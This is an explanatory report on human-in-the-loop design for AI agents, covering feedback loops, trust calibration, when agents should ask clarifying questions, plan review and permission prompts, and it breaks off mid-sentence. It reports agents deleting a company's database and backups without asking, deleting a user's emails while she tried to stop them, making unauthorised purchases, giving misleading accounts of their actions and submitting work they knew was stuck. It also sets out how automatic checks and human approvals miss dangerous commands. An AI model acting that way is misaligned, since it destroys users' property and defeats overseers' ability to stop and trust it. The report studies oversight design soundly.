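# Human-in-the-loop design for AI agents: user feedback, learned preferences and trust

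## What a user feedback loop is and what trust means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for a user by repeatedly using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. An agent has a human in the loop if its design lets a person influence it before, during or after it acts. In a feedback loop, a user reacts to something the agent has done or is about to do, the system stores the reaction or trains on it, and the agent later behaves differently as a result. Developers build these loops mainly to get better results and to keep agents safe. Many also hope that people who can steer an agent will trust it more.

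### How an agent's mistakes differ from a chatbot's

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes this loop and gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it may pull the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

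When a chatbot is wrong, a person usually has to act on the error before it does any harm. In November 2022, a man named Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares for a trip to his grandmother's funeral. It told him to book a regular ticket and claim part of the money back within 90 days. Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the airline had no such refund policy and that a Canadian tribunal found in Moffatt's favour. Moffatt could have checked the advice elsewhere before he bought the ticket, but an agent with access to his card could have bought it for him before he checked.

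In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and then the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the data, without asking anyone. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, but the company recovered the data. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it should have asked first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so this explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong.

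Email and money are exposed in the same way. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes how an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to its user Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. She tried repeatedly to stop it remotely while it was deleting them, and eventually had to intervene physically. Another entry, *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), lists credit card purchases that users had not authorised. Google's protocol for agent payments records what information each party to a disputed purchase received, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records don't help a user whose agent buys something she didn't approve. These single incidents show what kind of harm is possible but not how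 often agents go wrong, and some are known only from the affected person's account or a short summary.

Reading the agent's final output is a poor defence against such harm, because by then the file is gone or the payment has cleared. Testing before release doesn't fully prevent it either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. These limits explain the interest in having people who can intervene while the agent is working.

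Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies data from which the model learns. An agent's user may do all three at once, often without knowing that they are supplying data. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly. A human is "in" the loop only if they approve every consequential action, while someone who monitors and steps in on exceptions is "on" the loop. By that standard, most agents run without a human in the loop for most of their work. In the paper's sample of publicly available agent loops, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. The broad sense suits the study of feedback better, because a complaint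 made after one task can change how the agent does the next, even if nobody approved anything.

### Before, during and after: the case of Mara

Suppose that Mara travels often for work and has an agent that books her trips. It can search for fares, read her calendar, pay with the company card and email her the itinerary. Her meetings tend to move, so she prefers refundable fares, but at the start the agent has no way of knowing this. (Not every airline would let her do it. In November 2026 United banned agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.)

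Mara writes that she needs to be in Lyon from Tuesday to Thursday. She can first guide the agent before it does anything. It might ask whether the ticket has to be refundable, or show her a plan that includes "book the cheapest fare", which she can then edit. She might also state her preference unprompted. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, a survey of the field, that feedback at this stage prevents serious errors. But it takes effort up front, and Mara may have to answer questions about things the agent would have got right anyway.

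She can also intervene while the agent is working. Suppose it has found a cheap non-refundable ticket and reached the payment page, where a permission prompt lets her allow or refuse the purchase. She can refuse, or, if there is no prompt but she happens to be watching, she can press stop. A real fare is easier for her to judge than an abstract question. But this works only if the notification reaches her in time and the agent obeys, which Yue's agent did not.

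Otherwise Mara finds out that the ticket is non-refundable when the itinerary arrives, and she replies that she wanted a refundable one. Or she may cancel and rebook without replying, and the system has to infer her preference from what she did. Zou and colleagues note that feedback after a task interrupts nobody but has no effect on that task. The money for the Lyon trip may be lost. But this is the only point at which Mara can judge the whole result, including mistakes that neither she nor the agent thought to raise beforehand.

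### Where the reaction goes

Mara's feedback can end up in the current conversation, in a stored memory or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Where it ends up determines how widely it changes the agent's behavior.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour as a policy π<sub>θ</sub>(· | c), a probability distribution over what it does next, where θ is the model's weights and c is the context, the text the model is given at that moment. If the architecture is fixed, experience can therefore change later behaviour only by changing c or θ. A stored memory changes c, because the system keeps a note outside the model and puts it back into the context when a later task begins.

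If Mara's refusal stays in the conversation, the agent immediately looks for refundable fares for the rest of this booking, without any training. But the context window has limited room, and many agents reset when a task ends. Next month the agent picks the cheap fare again, and Mara has to repeat herself.

If the agent has a preference memory, a record it consults before acting, Mara's correction applies to all her later trips. It should not affect anyone else's, but *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that private memories can leak between users if the system doesn't keep them separate. The paper also observes that a stored preference can silently set a tool's defaults. For example, the booking tool might have a field for fare type, which the agent now fills in with "refundable" every time without telling Mara. This saves her from answering a question, but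 she also loses the chance to say that the cheap ticket is fine this time.

There is some evidence that an agent can apply past corrections using memory alone. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent whose weights never changed improved over repeated trials by storing rules of the form "when this happens, do that". It drew these rules from verdicts on its results and from corrections given afterwards. The rules also helped when a different model used them. However, the evaluator in that experiment was perfectly reliable, while real users sometimes answer late, wrongly or not at all.

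Training on the correction changes the weights, which usually affects many more users. A developer who trains on feedback from Mara and thousands of others releases one updated model to everybody. If business travellers complain the most, the agent may steer a student who wants the cheapest seat towards refundable fares. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues note that weight updates take a lot of resources and that an update which helps with one task can hurt others. A single correction is also hard to undo, because the weights have no separate entry for it that Mara could delete, as she could from a memory file. A developer can limit the effect to a single deployment by training a small add-on and leaving the base model unchanged, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did.

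Their experiment is one of the few that compare the two routes under the same conditions. A 9-billion-parameter model worked through 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. It succeeded 28.8% of the time when nothing carried over between tasks. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%, so most of the gain came without changing the weights. However, agents with past attempts in view often skipped inspecting and verifying the current task, which the weight updates partly corrected. Similarly, an agent that remembers the refund terms from Mara's last trip might not read the terms for this one. The feedback came from automatic graders, so the experiment shows that both routes can carry experience, but not how well they carry a real user's remarks.

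Feedback forms a loop only when it changes the agent's later behaviour. If Mara clicks a thumbs-down button and the company stores the click but never uses it, she has given feedback but there is no feedback loop. She can't see whether her click was used until the next booking.

### Trust and reliance

The standard vocabulary for trust in machines comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help her achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. Mara trusts her agent if she expects it to book the right ticket, and she relies on it if she lets it pay without checking the fare conditions.

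Trust influences how much a user relies on an agent but doesn't determine it. In Lee and See's model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Mara may approve a booking unread because she is boarding a train, even if she doesn't trust the agent much. She may also trust it completely but check every fare because her employer insists. A questionnaire about trust and a count of unchecked approvals therefore measure different things, so results from one aren't enough to establish the other.

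Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust, Lee and See's term for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust, the opposite error, leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A person can make both errors with the same agent. Suppose Mara's agent handles domestic flights almost perfectly but often misreads the fare rules of foreign airlines. If she holds one middling opinion of it, she will waste time checking domestic bookings and check too few of the foreign ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it isn't tied to particular functions of the agent. Her trust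 should also adjust over time, since an agent that was reliable in spring may not be after a model update.

Older evidence doesn't consistently show that trusting users are careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for the others. One explanation they consider is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. Higher trust is still not a success in itself. If the chance to give feedback makes Mara feel in control while the agent keeps misreading foreign fare rules, she is worse off than when she was sceptical.

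### Origins

The ideas behind these loops are older than language models. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the model selects the unlabelled examples that would probably teach it most and asks a person to label them. The theory treats that person as an infallible "oracle", but *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) notes that real people make mistakes. Research on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software can take the next step, applied the question of when to ask to everyday programs. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presented LookOut, a Microsoft scheduling assistant that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. Depending on that probability and on how bad a mistake would be, it did nothing,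 asked, or went ahead and filled in the calendar. Users could dismiss it or correct its entries, and it kept learning from what they did, so LookOut already combined all three of Mara's entry points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback added a way for feedback to change the model's weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that having a person score each of a system's actions as it happens takes too much effort and keeps the learner waiting. These methods therefore collect indirect judgements at the person's own pace, such as which of two answers is better.

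This leaves two questions to check against the evidence. The first is whether feedback improves what agents do, so that Mara's next ticket is refundable and nothing else gets worse. The second is whether taking part in the loop leads users to trust the agent as much as it deserves. Even if feedback clearly improves her agent, Mara may still trust it too much or too little.

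## Questions and plans put to the user before the agent acts

Before booking Mara's trip, an agent could ask her about the fare, airport, seat, luggage and departure time, but answering all of these questions would take her about as much effort as booking the trip herself. The agent therefore needs a rule for deciding which questions are worth her time.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask the user a question when the expected loss that the answer would prevent is greater than the burden of the interruption. If p is the probability that the agent's choice is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of the interruption, the agent should ask when p × L > c, or equivalently when p > c/L.

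Suppose a wrong fare costs Mara $120 and answering a question takes attention she values at $5. The agent should ask when the chance of error exceeds 5/120, or about 4.2%. If there is a 30% chance that the cheap fare is wrong, the expected loss is $36 and the agent should ask. At 3%, the expected loss is $3.60 and it should book without asking. If a bad choice of seat would cost her at most $4, the agent should not ask about the seat, however unsure it is.

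A fixed cutoff, such as "ask when less than 90% sure", ignores these stakes. An agent that is 92% sure about the fare would go ahead, accepting an expected loss of $9.60 to avoid a question that costs Mara $5. It would still interrupt her about the seat.

The calculation assumes that Mara's answer removes the risk and that the agent would otherwise buy the cheap ticket. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a more general version. The agent has a belief b, which assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action it could take now. For each question q, it simulates the possible answers, updates b after each one and finds the best action. It then averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is, to get V<sub>post</sub>(b, q). The value of the information is

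VoI(q) = V<sub>post</sub>(b, q) − V(b).

The agent picks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c and asks it if the result is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

This version accounts for good defaults. Say the refundable fare costs $40 more, and Mara wastes that $40 if her dates don't move. If there is a 30% chance that she needs the refundable fare, buying it without asking has an expected loss of 0.7 × $40 = $28, less than the $36 for the cheap fare. Asking would avoid that loss, so the question is worth $28. If the agent would book the same ticket whatever she answered, the question is worth nothing.

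Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, shopping and predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The best fixed confidence cutoff changed with the penalty for asking a question. But the method did worse when that penalty was highest. In one game, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0.

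The cost c is also hard to estimate. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent may interrupt and assigns a higher cost to questions that demand more effort or that the agent could have avoided. By that measure, "Does it have to be refundable?" should have a lower cost for Mara than "What are your fare preferences?"

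### How an agent can estimate its uncertainty

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the true chance of a wrong fare is 30% but the agent estimates 2%, it calculates an expected loss of $2.40 and buys the ticket without asking.

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), GPT-5.1 was also overconfident as an agent. Its stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of shopping, household and web tasks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the tasks and the prompt.

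A single confidence figure also combines two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because many products look alike or because the user never said which colour she wanted, and only the second calls for a question. Matsnev therefore had models separately rate how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and ask a question if the rating reached 0.5. Half the tasks were deliberately incomplete. On the household tasks, this raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless questions, by 73% over a single confidence figure. But GPT-5.1 asked in only about a tenth of the shopping tasks that needed a question. Average task success also fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because the extra reporting took attention away from the work.

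Training may help an agent predict its own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent when its stated confidence matched the task's outcome. The agent got better at predicting early on which tasks it would fail, and its success rate did not drop. It did not get better at predicting which attempts at a given task would fail. The evidence comes mainly from small models in two text-based environments.

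Another approach is to run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group k. If three of five runs pick the cheap fare and two pick the refundable one, the entropy is about 0.67. If all five pick the cheap fare, the entropy is zero and the agent appears certain.

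But all five runs can agree on a wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions. The method scored 0.58 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work in which the score was 0.88 for errors that varied between runs and 0.46 for errors that the model repeated every time.

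Ambiguous requests can be hard to detect. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a detector that makes small changes to the wording of a question and checks whether the answer changes. In one test with questions about images, it missed 164 of 540 ambiguous ones. Most of the missed questions didn't specify which object they were about, and the model had sometimes answered about the most obvious one without noting the ambiguity. The detector also wrongly flagged clear questions that were hard for the model, such as those that involved counting objects. Repeated runs also take a lot of computation. Taking 20 samples at each of 40 steps requires 800 calls to the model for one task.

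Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn unreliable confidence scores into a guaranteed error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Beforehand, the researchers label the correct option in 400 example situations and score each example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that option. For a success rate of 85%, they sort the scores from low to high and take roughly the 341st as the cutoff, q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

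Suppose q is 0.8, so the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If Mara's agent gives the cheap fare 55% and the refundable one 35%, it keeps both and asks. This threshold kept the correct option in about 85% of the examples, so it should do the same in about 85% of new cases from the same mix of situations. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but an agent with a worse model keeps more options and asks more often. In a kitchen task, the agent asked 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2-L and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5.

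KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with, but it could still need a lot. When a robot using KnowNo had to sort food over several steps, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against 38% with no help.

Mara doesn't have 400 labelled trips, and if the developer used other travellers' trips, the guaranteed success rate would hold on average across those travellers but not necessarily for her. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. Matsnev points out that most commercial models don't give developers access to the probabilities that such methods use. And the guarantee limits how often the agent is wrong but not how much its errors cost, so a $120 mistake counts the same as a $4 one.

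### Whether agents ask in practice

Most tests take a task that agents can already do, remove some information and let the agent ask a simulated user for it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) did this with software repair, and agents that could ask performed up to 74% better than agents that couldn't.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of tasks in tool use, office work and code repair. The share of attempts in which models asked questions ranged from 97% for GPT-5.2 on the tool-use tasks to zero for Gemini 3 Flash on code repair. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tool-use tasks with complete instructions, 47% with information missing, and 78% with information missing but the option to ask, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Asking therefore recovered a little over half of the loss. The simulated user was always available and had the missing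 information, so asking a real user would probably help less.

Asking more questions didn't always bring more benefit. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on these tasks, but Sonnet asked in only 73% of its attempts. Models also ask fewer questions when the user seems busy. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, and its gain in partial credit fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

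*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made the gaps harder to find. Each of its 300 tasks has three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick", and the agent can discover most of them only once it starts looking through the database or code. The score for asking penalises needless questions, so an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions gets 14.5%. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

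| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These drops are larger than a typical user would see, because Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can't pass without closing every gap. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude often did. But in 45% of one class of failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. A better estimate of uncertainty wouldn't be enough to fix that behavior.

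Agents are especially bad at asking about missing or unclear information when they can finish the task without it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools, in 20,160 runs. Agents asked in 8.5–10.7% of the incomplete runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, so the harness also affects how often agents ask. When a constraint was missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full instructions, and all of those runs broke the constraint.

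Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if each one that asked had then done as well as it did with full instructions. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. An agent can't be blamed for not guessing an unstated rule, but it could check with the user before taking a step that such rules often cover. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a related problem with vague instructions for running software systems, where agents changed the wrong thing or more than the user intended. Mara's preference is an unstated constraint. A non-refundable ticket also gets her to Lyon, so the agent can complete the booking without seeing any sign of a mistake.

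Agents also tend to ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points during a task. In one set of tasks, agents that were told the real goal 10% of the way through had a success rate of 0.78, against 0.40 for those that were never told. By 70% of the way through, knowing the goal no longer helped. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. In 300 further sessions where models could ask at any point, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%, both too late for a question about the goal.

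Telling a model to ask when necessary isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They instead train the model with one reward for asking when the request is ambiguous and another for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions about information that was really missing and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with software tasks. However, training can produce a model that asks to avoid risk, whether or not the user benefits.

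### Reviewing the plan

To ask a good question, an agent has to notice that it is missing information. If it shows the user a plan, the user can notice the problem even when the agent doesn't. Mara's agent may be 98% sure that she wants the cheapest fare, but when she reads "book the cheapest fare", she can see right away that the plan is wrong.

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is built around this idea (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its lead agent first checks whether the request is clear and asks a question if it isn't. It then writes a plan in ordinary language, giving each step a title, details and the name of the sub-agent that will do it. For Mara's trip, the steps might be to find flights that arrive by Tuesday morning, book the cheapest and email her the itinerary. She can edit the steps directly, comment on them in a message or ask for a new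 plan. The lead agent revises the plan, shows it to her again and starts work only when she accepts it.

As it works, the lead agent keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. If the flight has sold out, the agent returns to the planning stage and asks Mara to approve a new plan. She can also pause the agent and change the remaining steps.

Showing users a plan lets them contribute information that the agent's questions wouldn't bring up. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request isn't ambiguous, but the user may know that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger.

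Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system for scientific researchers, puts the plan inside a shared document. The user and the agent write the plan together and can each carry out steps, so a researcher can keep the parts that need her judgement. According to Mozannar and colleagues, though, Cocoa's agent, unlike Magentic-UI, can't hand a step back to the user partway through or revise the plan outside the planning stage.

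Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and running code. Running on GPT-4o, it solved 30.3% on its own. With a simulated user that commented on plans and answered requests for help, it solved 42.6% when the user was a stronger model and 51.9% when the user was also GPT-4o but had extra information about each task. With the better-informed user, the agent asked for help during only 10% of tasks.

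Plan review may account for only some of this gain, which looks large for so little effort. The extra information was a human-written plan for solving the task, which often contained the answer. The researchers told the simulated user not to reveal the answer, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI gave one. In the 18% of tasks where Magentic-UI produced no final answer, the simulated user supplied one. The experiment shows that a well-informed helper improves results, but not how much of the improvement comes from correcting plans.

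In a study with 12 real users, seven edited the agent's plans to add their own preferences, as Mara would. But three found that the agent didn't adopt their changes, and five complained of wordy plans or steps that combined several things. One participant admitted being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because the system was unfamiliar. If Mara skims a long plan and misses the word "cheapest", the review hasn't protected her, and she may trust the booking more because she approved it.

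Delay was the most common complaint in the study, and plan review adds to it because the agent can't start until the user responds. Three participants found it excessive to have to approve a plan after requesting a change to it, but five wanted more questions when a task was vague. Two preferred to get several questions at once, although the automated grader that Pu and colleagues used counts a compound question as a fault.

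A plan can also read well but be wrong because the agent wrote it before looking into the task. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written description of its database tasks, without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A plan made at that point would look complete because most of the problems would not have appeared yet. Mara might approve "book a refundable fare", and the agent might then find on the airline's payment page that "refundable" means a voucher minus a $60 fee. Her approval doesn't settle whether that is good enough, so the agent should ask her before paying.

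## Approving, interrupting and stopping the agent while it works

Mara's agent is on the airline's payment page, asking her to allow or refuse the purchase of a ticket. The ticket is labeled "refundable," but the refund is only a voucher, minus a $60 fee. Mara is in a meeting, and this is the agent's thirtieth request today.

### How a permission prompt works

To buy a ticket or delete a file, a language model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness carries it out. A permission prompt is a pause between those two steps. The harness first checks the request against its rules, which allow some actions and forbid others. If no rule applies, it shows the request to the user and waits. The tool runs if the user approves; otherwise, the harness passes the refusal back to the model, which has to try something else.

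Many prompts also let users give lasting permission, which covers actions they haven't seen yet. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex separate approval of a single action from permission that lasts for a session or longer.

Approval prompts can prevent harm that a check of the finished work would miss. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers. For example, an agent can delete a backup while fixing a bug and still deliver code that passes every test.

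Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for them.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) had put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

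These figures suggest, but don't prove, that people click through prompts without reading them. Most commands are safe, and a careful user would approve those too. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and someone who reads none will have almost the same approval rate. Commands and plans also aren't directly comparable. A user may reject a plan just to change a detail, which is easy before the work has begun, and a plan in ordinary language is easier to judge than a line of code.

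Users' settings show more clearly that they want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

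Some prompts are hard to judge even for people who read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Mara would have the same problem if her prompt read "submit payment form" and left out the voucher and the fee.

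Approval fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and that a tool shouldn't take it as a sign that the user wants the same decision automated. If Mara has allowed 20 purchases in a row, her agent can't conclude that she doesn't want to see the next one.

Code review, a related task, provides independent evidence of declining attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared people's earlier and later reviews of code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Over the same period, approval of code written by people fell, and the agents' submissions didn't get smaller. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload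 fits the whole pattern better than reviewers correctly learning to trust the agents more, since the code also waited longer for review.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check, a model that reviews an agent's actions before they run.

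The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
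| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both people and models.

The 0.6-point gain comes from a design in which testers had to answer a stream of mostly harmless prompts. Someone who saw three prompts a day, each with a plain description of the consequences, might catch far more, but the study didn't test that.

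Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and can't show whether any one person's attention faded. If quick, careless testers were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, that would explain part of the drop.

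A low catch rate changes the calculation of when to interrupt the user. The rule p × L > c assumed that the user's answer removes the risk. If she catches a wrong action only with probability d, the prompt is worth showing when

d × p × L > c.

With a 30% chance of a wrong $120 ticket, the expected loss is $36. If Mara caught errors at the testers' early rate, a prompt would save her $6.12 on average, slightly more than the $5 it costs in attention. At the later rate it would save $1.80 and wouldn't be worth showing. A needless prompt may also make her less likely to catch the next error, which the formula doesn't include.

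There are several reasons to be cautious about the study. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a deleted database wouldn't have hurt them, and a developer whose own customers' data was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic's article also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and catch rates mean little without one, since a check that blocks everything catches every dangerous command.

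An earlier version of the check did somewhat worse on a harder test that Anthropic described in March. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These actions were probably less obvious than the planted commands, because the agent was trying to help and had taken a reasonable idea too far.

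Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. Between May and June 2026, the company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and had a model grade them for harm. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so a gap could appear simply because the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

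Even so, these doubts would not easily reverse the testers' result, because the gap is so large. Real developers would have to be more than six times as attentive as the testers to do as well as the check on the planted commands. The evidence that the check outperforms someone who carefully reviews a few actions is much weaker. Anthropic itself wrote in March that the check is "arguably a regression" for people who do this, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

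### Asking only about the actions that matter

A system can decide when to ask for approval based on how easily the user could undo an action and how much harm it could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends placing human decisions at set points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because people can't approve each step once agents carry out long chains of actions. According to *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. The developer should decide how to handle payments, deletions and messages to other people, though these don't all need the same treatment.

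For Mara's agent, the sorting might look like this:

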